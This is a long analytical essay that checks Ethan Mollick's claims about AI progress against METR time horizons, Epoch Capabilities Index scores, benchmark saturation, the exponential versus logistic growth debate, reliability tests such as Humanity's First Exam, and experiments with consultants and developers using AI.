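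Even people at METR who distrusted the 12-hour estimate took it as a sign of rapid progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she had joined METR and wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, although she did not take the 12 hours literally.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Tokenfeed reports that METR estimated the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and that only five of the 228 tasks were longer than 16 hours. Mollick's 17-hour figure appears to be for this model, and it falls just inside the range METR warned about. The pace is again less uncertain than the horizon,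 since the low end of the interval would mean seven doublings since GPT-4, or one every 5.3 months, and the high end almost ten, or one every 3.8 months.

METR knew it needed longer tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. METR typically has about four people try each task, which would bring the total to $32,000, assuming it could find four experienced programmers free for a month. METR would also have to pay any who failed.

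The times for long tasks are mostly estimates. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In another January note, on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that consistent errors in these estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. The shortest doubling times call for caution mainly because the newest models' horizons depend on these estimates.

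### The 17 weeks

METR updated the chart with a new measurement on 20 November, a month after Mollick's post, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

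That roughly matches the old chart's trend. Mollick was already using GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after the 17-hour figure. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 17 hours would grow to about 45 in that time.

Seventeen 40-hour working weeks are 680 hours, which is 40 times as long as 17 hours, or 5.3 doublings. Mollick's post appeared about six months after he handed in the draft. If both numbers measured the same thing, the horizon had been doubling about every five weeks, roughly four times as fast as over the previous three years. METR's update a month later would then have shown almost none of the increase.

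Mollick does not name the studies behind the figure, but one possible source is a set of programming tests called MirrorCode. *Task-Completion Time Horizons as Core AI Capability Metric*, an online summary of METR's work, mentions preliminary MirrorCode results in which some models handled coding jobs that take weeks. Such a result shows that a model can do at least some very long tasks, but it does not establish the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With the β of 0.7 from the earlier example, a model with a one-week horizon would have about a 5% chance of finishing a 17-week task. Researchers who found one such success could truthfully report that AI had done 17 weeks of work.

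Other people have tried to extend METR's chart by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) describes one such conversion in order to criticise it. That conversion gives the best model as of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. In METR's 2025 paper, 50% horizons were roughly five times as long as 80% horizons. If that ratio still held, the model's 50% horizon would be a little over three working weeks, well above METR's November figure but far below 17 weeks.

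Horizons this long have a more basic problem. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. It wants work in which each step depends on what came before, like debugging a complicated system where every fix reveals a new fault. Cotra points out that a typical hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people, but projects lasting weeks often can. She wonders whether the idea of a time horizon breaks down at that length. For agents that can start other agents, a precisely specified 17-week project might amount to a few hundred short jobs and some coordination.

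That could still be 17 weeks of work for an employer, but it would not show that AI can stay on course through four months of decisions that depend on one another. METR's January note describes a similar difficulty with a three-year horizon, since it is unclear whether the AI would get feedback from a manager, as an employee does, or do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks involved an exchange with a person, so its data could not settle the question. METR's one week is the most defensible figure for autumn 2026, though 17 weeks may be right for some large programming projects whose results a computer can check.

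### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

Mollick presents the chart as a measure of how much human work AI can do from one prompt, with success at least half the time. METR's claim is narrower because its tasks are nearly all about software. Follow-up research found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models processed images poorly. If that ratio still held in April 2026, 17 hours of programming would correspond to about 10 to 26 minutes of using menus and windows. METR accepts that horizons differ greatly between fields, but replies that those in other fields have also been growing exponentially. That growth supports Mollick's argument that AI is improving fast, but a manager in another line of work can't use it to judge how long a task to delegate.

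Success half the time is also too low for much of what people would like to hand over. METR wrote in its January note that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially if errors are costly and hard to spot. METR has answered the charge that it chose a flattering threshold by arguing that the trend hardly depends on the choice. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. It expects the trend at that level to look similar, which is plausible but untested.

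The people METR timed were also new to each task. When contractors fixed a few real problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the code. METR tried models on the same problems, and their results fitted the contractors' times. On that evidence, 17 hours of a contractor's work might take somebody who knows the project between one and three and a half hours. METR recommends thinking of the horizon as what a new hire or freelancer could do.

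Ordinary work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, but Kwa and colleagues could not check whether this pattern continues for work as messy as writing a research paper.

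Results from inside the AI companies help to fill that gap. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later the company published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving running models. The two reports are compatible because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at about half of those that take a few hours. Only the second report offers something like a time horizon, and its results suggest a few hours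 at most.

Naam uses the OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that the 26.7-hour estimate is 133 times OpenAI's own 80% horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the best model from any company against the models OpenAI and Google were using. When Naam compares equivalent models, the estimates are still 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's.

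Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses. METR made sure that a person could complete every task in its original set, but a company's researchers may ask an agent to do something impossible. If 15% of their requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so 80% is a harsh threshold for real work. The 46% figure is less sensitive to this problem, but it is also far below what a reader would expect from METR's chart.

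METR's November update included two kinds of work that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody can yet give a doubling time for this sort of ability, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. They may matter more to Mollick's readers than the original chart, because he wants the conjurer to judge whether a piece of work is any good.

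METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on research directly, instead of inferring it from test tasks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence from the company. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

One criticism of the original chart is that AI companies train their models on tasks very similar to the ones it uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, which OpenAI had said it was targeting. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. METR's January note largely supports the point about training. Any task that software can score can also be used for training, which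 makes it hard to build tests that don't overestimate performance in real use. The models' gains on such tasks are real, but a company that wants the same gains on other work needs a way to score it.

A longer horizon may also reflect more computing instead of more skill. METR lets models work until they reach a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. A model that can draft, test and revise a hundred times may succeed where one that stops after ten attempts fails, even if it is no better at any single step. For the 2025 paper, METR had people read failed attempts by GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model. Of GPT-4's 31 failures, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of o1's 32. This is evidence that models became more skilled at learning from mistakes, and that skill also lets them make good use of more time or tokens.

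Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more. They offer this as a hypothesis for why OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text have broken from their earlier trend while broader measures of ability have not. If it is right, extra computing and skill are hard to separate, because a weaker model would waste much of the extra computing. Either way, METR's chart does not show what the computing costs. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

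## Model rankings, prices and test scores, and whether progress is exponential

Besides METR's chart, Mollick's release-day post has charts of which company had the best model, how many models have passed GPT-4, what a correct answer costs, and how unevenly AI's skills have grown. AI agents researched and drew these charts, so their numbers are worth comparing with data that somebody else collected. The most useful data come from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

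### Leaders and followers

Mollick writes that twenty models have been the best in the world at some point since GPT-4 lost its lead in early 2024, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI's table, which runs to mid-August 2026, has 17 models that set a new record after GPT-4: 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. At least one more followed in September, so twenty is about right.

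The number depends more on how often companies release models than on how much the models improve. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 in October 2025 by 0.3 points on Epoch's scale, although the 90% interval for its score was more than three points wide. A company that split one big improvement into five releases could take the lead five times. The more interesting finding is that no fourth company took the lead, though xAI came close in July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored 146.9 and the leader had 147.5. A slightly different set of benchmarks might have put Grok 4 first.

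Mollick also counts 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release. Epoch's table has about 140. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but only about 15 of the 140 fall inside its 90% interval, so the uncertainty hardly affects the total. A longer list of models could well reach 180.

Many of the 180 models above GPT-4 are open-weight, so its level of ability will stay available whatever the three leading companies decide. In June, Mollick put the best open-weight models, all Chinese, six to 12 months behind the American leaders. Epoch's figures suggest a slightly shorter gap for the best Chinese model in the table, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level OpenAI had passed in March.

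Mollick's claim that 19 of these models run on a modern smartphone is harder to check. The main limit is memory. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, which a recent phone can hold. Among models whose names in Epoch's table give a size below ten billion parameters, Microsoft's phi-3-small, from April 2024, scores highest, at 121.6, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. But the table has almost no models that small from 2025 or 2026, and developers have learned to do much more with fewer parameters. Falcon-180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored 111.7 in September 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about a ninth as many, scored 136.8 two years later. It is therefore plausible that 19 phone-sized models beat GPT-4, at least on benchmarks.

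### The price of a correct answer

Mollick's old favourite benchmark, the one that stumps graduate students, is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 as a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Mollick, one correct answer used to cost 30 cents in AI usage and now costs 0.04 cents.

That is a 750-fold drop, or about nine and a half halvings. If it took the 30 months between the two books, the price halved roughly every three months.

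The cost of a correct answer is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an attempt with an old model costs 15 cents and half of its answers are right. Each correct answer then costs 30 cents. If an attempt with a newer, much smaller model costs 0.036 cents and 90% of its answers are right, each correct answer costs 0.04 cents. So the cost of a correct answer can fall because computing gets cheaper, because a smaller model can now do the job, or because the model makes fewer mistakes. GPQA may somewhat overstate the ability of small models, since its questions have been public for three years and the models' training data may include similar material.

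The chart tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, which can fall while the best available results get more expensive. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a critique of Mollick from spring 2026, gives the cost per attempt on Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $0.0015 and solved almost none of them, OpenAI's o1 cost 83 cents, and GPT-5.4, the leader at the time, cost $8.08. A business that needs answers of the quality GPT-4 gave in 2023 can now get them for almost nothing, but Mollick's chart is a poor guide to what someone will pay for agents that do days of work, because that work requires the best models.

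### The otter

Mollick has for years given image and video generators the prompt "Otter on an Airplane Using Wifi". In the October post, he writes in a heading that the test "has fallen", and below it he shows what Midjourney, the best image generator at the time, produced from the prompt 30 months earlier.

Anyone can see the improvement in a gallery of otters, but nobody scores the pictures, so they can't show whether progress was exponential or steady. They are also better evidence of how good an image looks than of how closely it follows instructions. In *What's Wrong with This Picture?*, a reader reran a more elaborate prompt that Mollick had published. It asked for otter scientists at a whiteboard explaining the otter test, with a wall full of photographs of otters on planes using laptops. The reader was surprised by how few of the images did what the prompt asked. Those were older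 models, and newer ones may do better, but one famous prompt judged by Mollick would be a weak test of that.

### Exponential or logistic

Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In a March 2026 newsletter post, *The Shape of the Thing*, Mollick showed four benchmark charts with exponential curves and argued that most graphs of AI ability look like METR's.

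All four charts plotted percentages, which can't grow exponentially for long because they can't pass 100%. This is the basis of the spring critique. On the GPQA chart, the fitted curve reached 100% at the end of 2025 and then went flat. The eight newest models all scored below the curve, whereas a curve that fits well has points on both sides. The scores ran from about 12% to 94%, and the critique argues that even a straight line would fit them better than the exponential, and that an S-shaped logistic curve would fit better still.

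The problem is clear in GDPval, which measures how often models beat human professionals at realistic work tasks, so scores can't exceed 100%. The fitted curve stood at 87% on 5 March and doubled every 237 days. At that rate, it would have passed 100% about 48 days later, around 21 April, and reached 170% by the day *Co-Existence* came out.

The other charts offered less evidence. GDPval had five data points, Pencil Puzzle Bench seven, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, nine. Many different curves will closely fit so few points.

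Low scores are no help in telling the two kinds of growth apart. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Here are an exponential and a logistic curve that both pass through those two scores:

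| Date | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (actual score) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| March 2026 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| July 2026 (actual score) | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| April 2027 | 104% | 59% |
| January 2028 | 668% | 91% |

In March 2026 the curves are 0.3 percentage points apart, too close for any realistic amount of testing to distinguish. Nine months after the last score, the scores they predict are completely different, and the exponential curve predicts an impossible one.

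Mollick has conceded the point about the word "exponential." The critique quotes a post on X in which he claimed "Exponential improvements* everywhere" but explained that he "technically" meant logistic improvement. It reasonably objects that the newsletter post left this explanation out. In September Mollick still wrote that "We are still on an exponential curve of AI development." The October post at least bases the claim on measures without a ceiling at 100%. For GPQA, it charts the falling price of a correct answer, which can keep halving.

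But the critique goes too far when it treats flattening scores as evidence that AI is improving more slowly. A score has to level off once a model can answer nearly all the questions, however fast the model is improving. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That leaves later models almost no room to score higher. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and FrontierMath scores could not have shown that advance.

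Logistic growth partly reconciles the two sides, because if the share of successes grows logistically, the odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure, grow exponentially. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI went from one success for every 39 failures to one for every five. On the logistic curve in the table, the odds keep multiplying by about 7.5 every nine months, even as the percentage flattens near the top. Whether that counts as exponential progress depends on whether one cares about the percentage or the odds, and an employer who has to pay for every failure might well care about the odds.

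### One scale for many benchmarks

To find out whether AI itself is levelling off, researchers need a scale that doesn't run out when a test does. The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to provide one. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, or index score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is high if the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the benchmark score a lot. It is low if the questions range from easy to very hard. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known benchmark scores. One version of the index used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

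Epoch links the benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American maths competition. GPT-5 got 87% on the mock competition and 25% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. Epoch can therefore place GPT-5 far above GPT-4, even though GSM8K is too easy for GPT-5 and FrontierMath is too hard for GPT-4. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. It has no true zero, so a model with 150 points is not 20% more capable than one with 125.

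With this formula, scores follow an S-curve as capability rises steadily. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 98%. Each step is ten points of capability, but the last adds only ten percentage points to the score. Under Epoch's formula, models that keep improving at a constant rate would produce the flattening that the critique found in Mollick's charts.

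It also explains why Epoch's chart is roughly a straight line while METR's curves upward. The two organisations use nearly the same formula, but METR's uses the logarithm of the time horizon where Epoch's uses capability. Adding a fixed amount to a number's logarithm multiplies the number by a fixed factor. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, Epoch's index rose by 29 points and METR's horizon went from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, so the horizon doubled about every four points on average. METR's chart would also look roughly straight if it were drawn with a logarithmic axis.

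Neither METR's measure nor Epoch's shows the true shape of progress. Measured in hours, METR's horizon rose by almost ten between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after rising by a little over two in all the years before. Hardly anyone would say that AI improved more in those six months than in its whole earlier history. On Epoch's scale the same step was five points, compared with 24 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But Epoch's even spacing comes partly from its choice of formula, and a rise from 150 to 160 isn't necessarily the same size, in practical terms, as one from 130 to 140. "Exponential" accurately describes the growth in METR's horizons, but it has no precise meaning for AI's abilities in general unless the unit is specified.

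A change of pace is easier to look for, because one can measure progress before and after on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined maths score, and WeirdML, a test in which models write code for machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the following months, and repeated this with later dates.

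Three of the four measures had sped up. Overall, two straight lines described progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated progress on the index at 14 points a year, up from six.

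WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not concentrated on training models for such conditions. The other measures mostly cover maths and programming, where software can score the answers, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Changes in the tests could also account for part of the measured acceleration, because many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 reward the step-by-step reasoning that the new models are good at.

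Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale mean that METR's horizons grew exponentially, first at one rate and then at a faster one. This supports Mollick's description of the chart better than it supports the idea that growth keeps accelerating, although Epoch could not rule out some curves with continuing acceleration.

By November 2026 the scores still showed no sign of levelling off. Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June, predicted a leading score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 in September. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch's newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, and Epoch reported a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Two models at the top of the range might mean that progress has sped up again, or they might be luck. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new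 results come in, so a difference of a point or two means little. These scores make it hard to argue that AI reached a ceiling in 2026, but they do not rule out a later one, because a logistic curve can look straight or even steepen for a long time before it bends.

### Uneven skills and Humanity's First Exam

An index that gives each model a single score hides the unevenness across skills that Mollick cares about most. He illustrates it with a chart and gives maths and long-form writing as the extremes. These skills are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Maths has right answers but long-form writing needs a judge, so 60% on a test of one has no particular relation to 60% on a test of the other. A better check is to give people and models the same questions and see whether the same ones are hard for both.

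Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with 544 questions that are meant to be easy. Google, where the researchers work, launched the test on 24 November with a hackathon on AI reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

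The team collected embarrassing AI mistakes from social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models failed it at least once. Four people then tried each question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the team dropped it if fewer than three got it right. After removing ambiguous questions, the team had 136, each with three close variants. A variant might rename the people in a puzzle or rearrange a picture.

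The researchers then ran 18 models six times on every question. The usual score is the share of single attempts that succeed. Their stricter score is the chance that a model answers a question and all three variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
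| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 attempts right on only about 70% of questions. It did so on 92.4% because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Asking such a model again is therefore a poor way to catch its mistakes. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

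A model could fail one version of a puzzle and solve others with the same logic. In one set of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced only 11. The team had checked that all four had the same logic and an unambiguous answer. A person who saw a model solve one of the other three would have had no reason to distrust it on the fourth.

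As the jagged frontier implies, different things were difficult for people and for models. People did worst on maths and reasoning and best on pictures, while models did best on maths and worst on pictures. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the easier a skill was for people, the harder it tended to be for AI. Counting objects, one of the examples on Mollick's website, was among the models' weakest skills and people's strongest. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, and miscounting alone accounted for 23%.

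Letting models think for longer helped far less with pictures than with maths. Extra reasoning can correct arithmetic mistakes, but it does little if the model has misread the picture. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% in maths and algorithms, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

The results also relate to another of Mollick's examples, knowing when to say "I don't know". Kelly and colleagues found that models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong attempts. Anthropic's models expressed at least some doubt in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often models also expressed doubt when they were right, so users can't yet treat doubt as a sign that an answer is wrong.

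Two other tests from November also found weaknesses in models' vision. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can put visual clues together into a whole. On the same 60 items, three models scored between 18% and 30% and two people averaged 67%, though none of the models was among that month's strongest. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 picture questions that people answer easily and found consistent weaknesses.

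Humanity's First Exam overstates how often AI fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already got wrong. Its comparison may also favor people. The human testers got 90.8% of the final questions right, less than the best models did on a single attempt, and the researchers didn't require them to be right 16 times in a row. A person who is right 90.8% of the time and errs at random would do that about one time in five. People would probably do better, since their mistakes are unlikely to be completely random, but the paper gives no figure. The reversed order of difficulty is stronger evidence for Mollick than the size of the reliability gap.

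Some of these weaknesses are already shrinking fast. Mollick was using Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. The strict score for vision rose from about 30% with 5.1 to 62% with 5.2. The researchers had finished writing the questions before either version came out, so the gain can't come just from choosing questions that the older one failed. Anyone whose job depends on AI being bad at counting things in pictures should probably test the newest model every few months, which is roughly what Mollick recommends.

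## Experiments and records of people working with AI

Benchmarks mostly measure how models perform alone, but Mollick's advice is for people who work with them. He helped to run several of the best-known experiments on people working with AI. The three his terms come from used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models overtook long ago, so their results are not a good guide to the size of effects today. They are still useful as evidence of how people behaved, especially when the AI was wrong.

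### Consultants and product developers

In the 2023 experiment that introduced the jagged frontier, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short lesson in prompting. About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as thinking up a product for a neglected market. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders scored their work about 40% higher. Consultants who had done badly on a warm-up task without AI improved by 43%, and those who had done well improved by 17%.

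The other half got a problem that the researchers had designed to fool GPT-4. The consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet would mislead anyone who had not read the interviews carefully. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Graders rated the AI users' recommendations as better advice even when the answer was wrong. Because the researchers picked a task that GPT-4 would fail, the experiment shows how badly AI can mislead skilled people but doesn't measure how often it does so in ordinary work.

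In 2024 Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, again including Mollick, ran an experiment at Procter & Gamble, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025). They asked 776 professionals to propose new products for their own business units, with or without AI, either alone or in pairs of one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Expert judges rated people working alone with AI 0.37 standard deviations above people working alone without it, enough to move a median proposal to about the 64th percentile. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 above the same baseline, and pairs with AI 0.39. So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also nearly erased the tendency of research and development specialists to propose technical ideas and commercial specialists to propose commercial ones. The experiment tested only proposals, and good proposals don't always lead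 to products that sell.

For the third study, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 of the BCG consultants who had worked on the brand problem. They classed about 60% of the consultants as cyborgs, 14% as centaurs and 27% as "self-automators", who gave GPT-4 the whole problem and changed little of its answer. The centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. The researchers concluded that centaurs had deepened their knowledge of the business, cyborgs had become better at using AI, and self-automators had done neither.

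A self-automator behaves much like a conjurer who skips the last step of judging the result. But the study can't establish that a self-automator would have done better as a centaur, because the consultants chose their own way of working, and those who already understood the problem may have been more likely to divide it up sensibly.

### Developers with and without AI

Researchers have studied programmers more than any other group, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. The first trials suggested that AI made them more productive. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments on 4,867 developers and found that those with an AI code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was about ten percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024),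 a randomised trial inside one company, found that developers with AI were about 21% faster.

METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon chart, then got the opposite result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers do 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

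The study included only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The tools also dated from early 2025 and were mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is harder to dismiss. It means that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains.

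METR tried again from August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have shown it stayed out of the study.

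Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 in the first trial, so the lower rate probably put some people off too. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

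Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, so AI saves about half the time. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

Agents also made tasks harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long the first task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer, compared with about 6% overall. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured high speed-ups, and it could not include tasks that developers never submitted.

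METR (2026) also published a survey in May, in which the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI but thought the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Even if both medians are too high, the gap between them suggests that respondents use AI partly for things that are quick to make but not worth much.

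### Handing work over and working alongside

Few experiments compare delegating work to AI with collaborating more closely with it. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen and colleagues (2025) had regular users of GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers as they write code, also try an agent called OpenHands. The agent got more done with less effort from users, including some tasks they might not otherwise have finished, but they had trouble understanding what it had done.

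Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic measured that loss of understanding more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete exercises with a Python library new to them, and randomly gave half an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work.

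Scores varied widely within the AI group. People who had the assistant write all the code, or who kept pasting errors back for it to fix, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or who generated code and then asked questions until they understood it, scored 65% or more. Only a few people followed each pattern, and again they chose it themselves. Still, the results resemble those for the consultants, although the tasks, people and models were all different.

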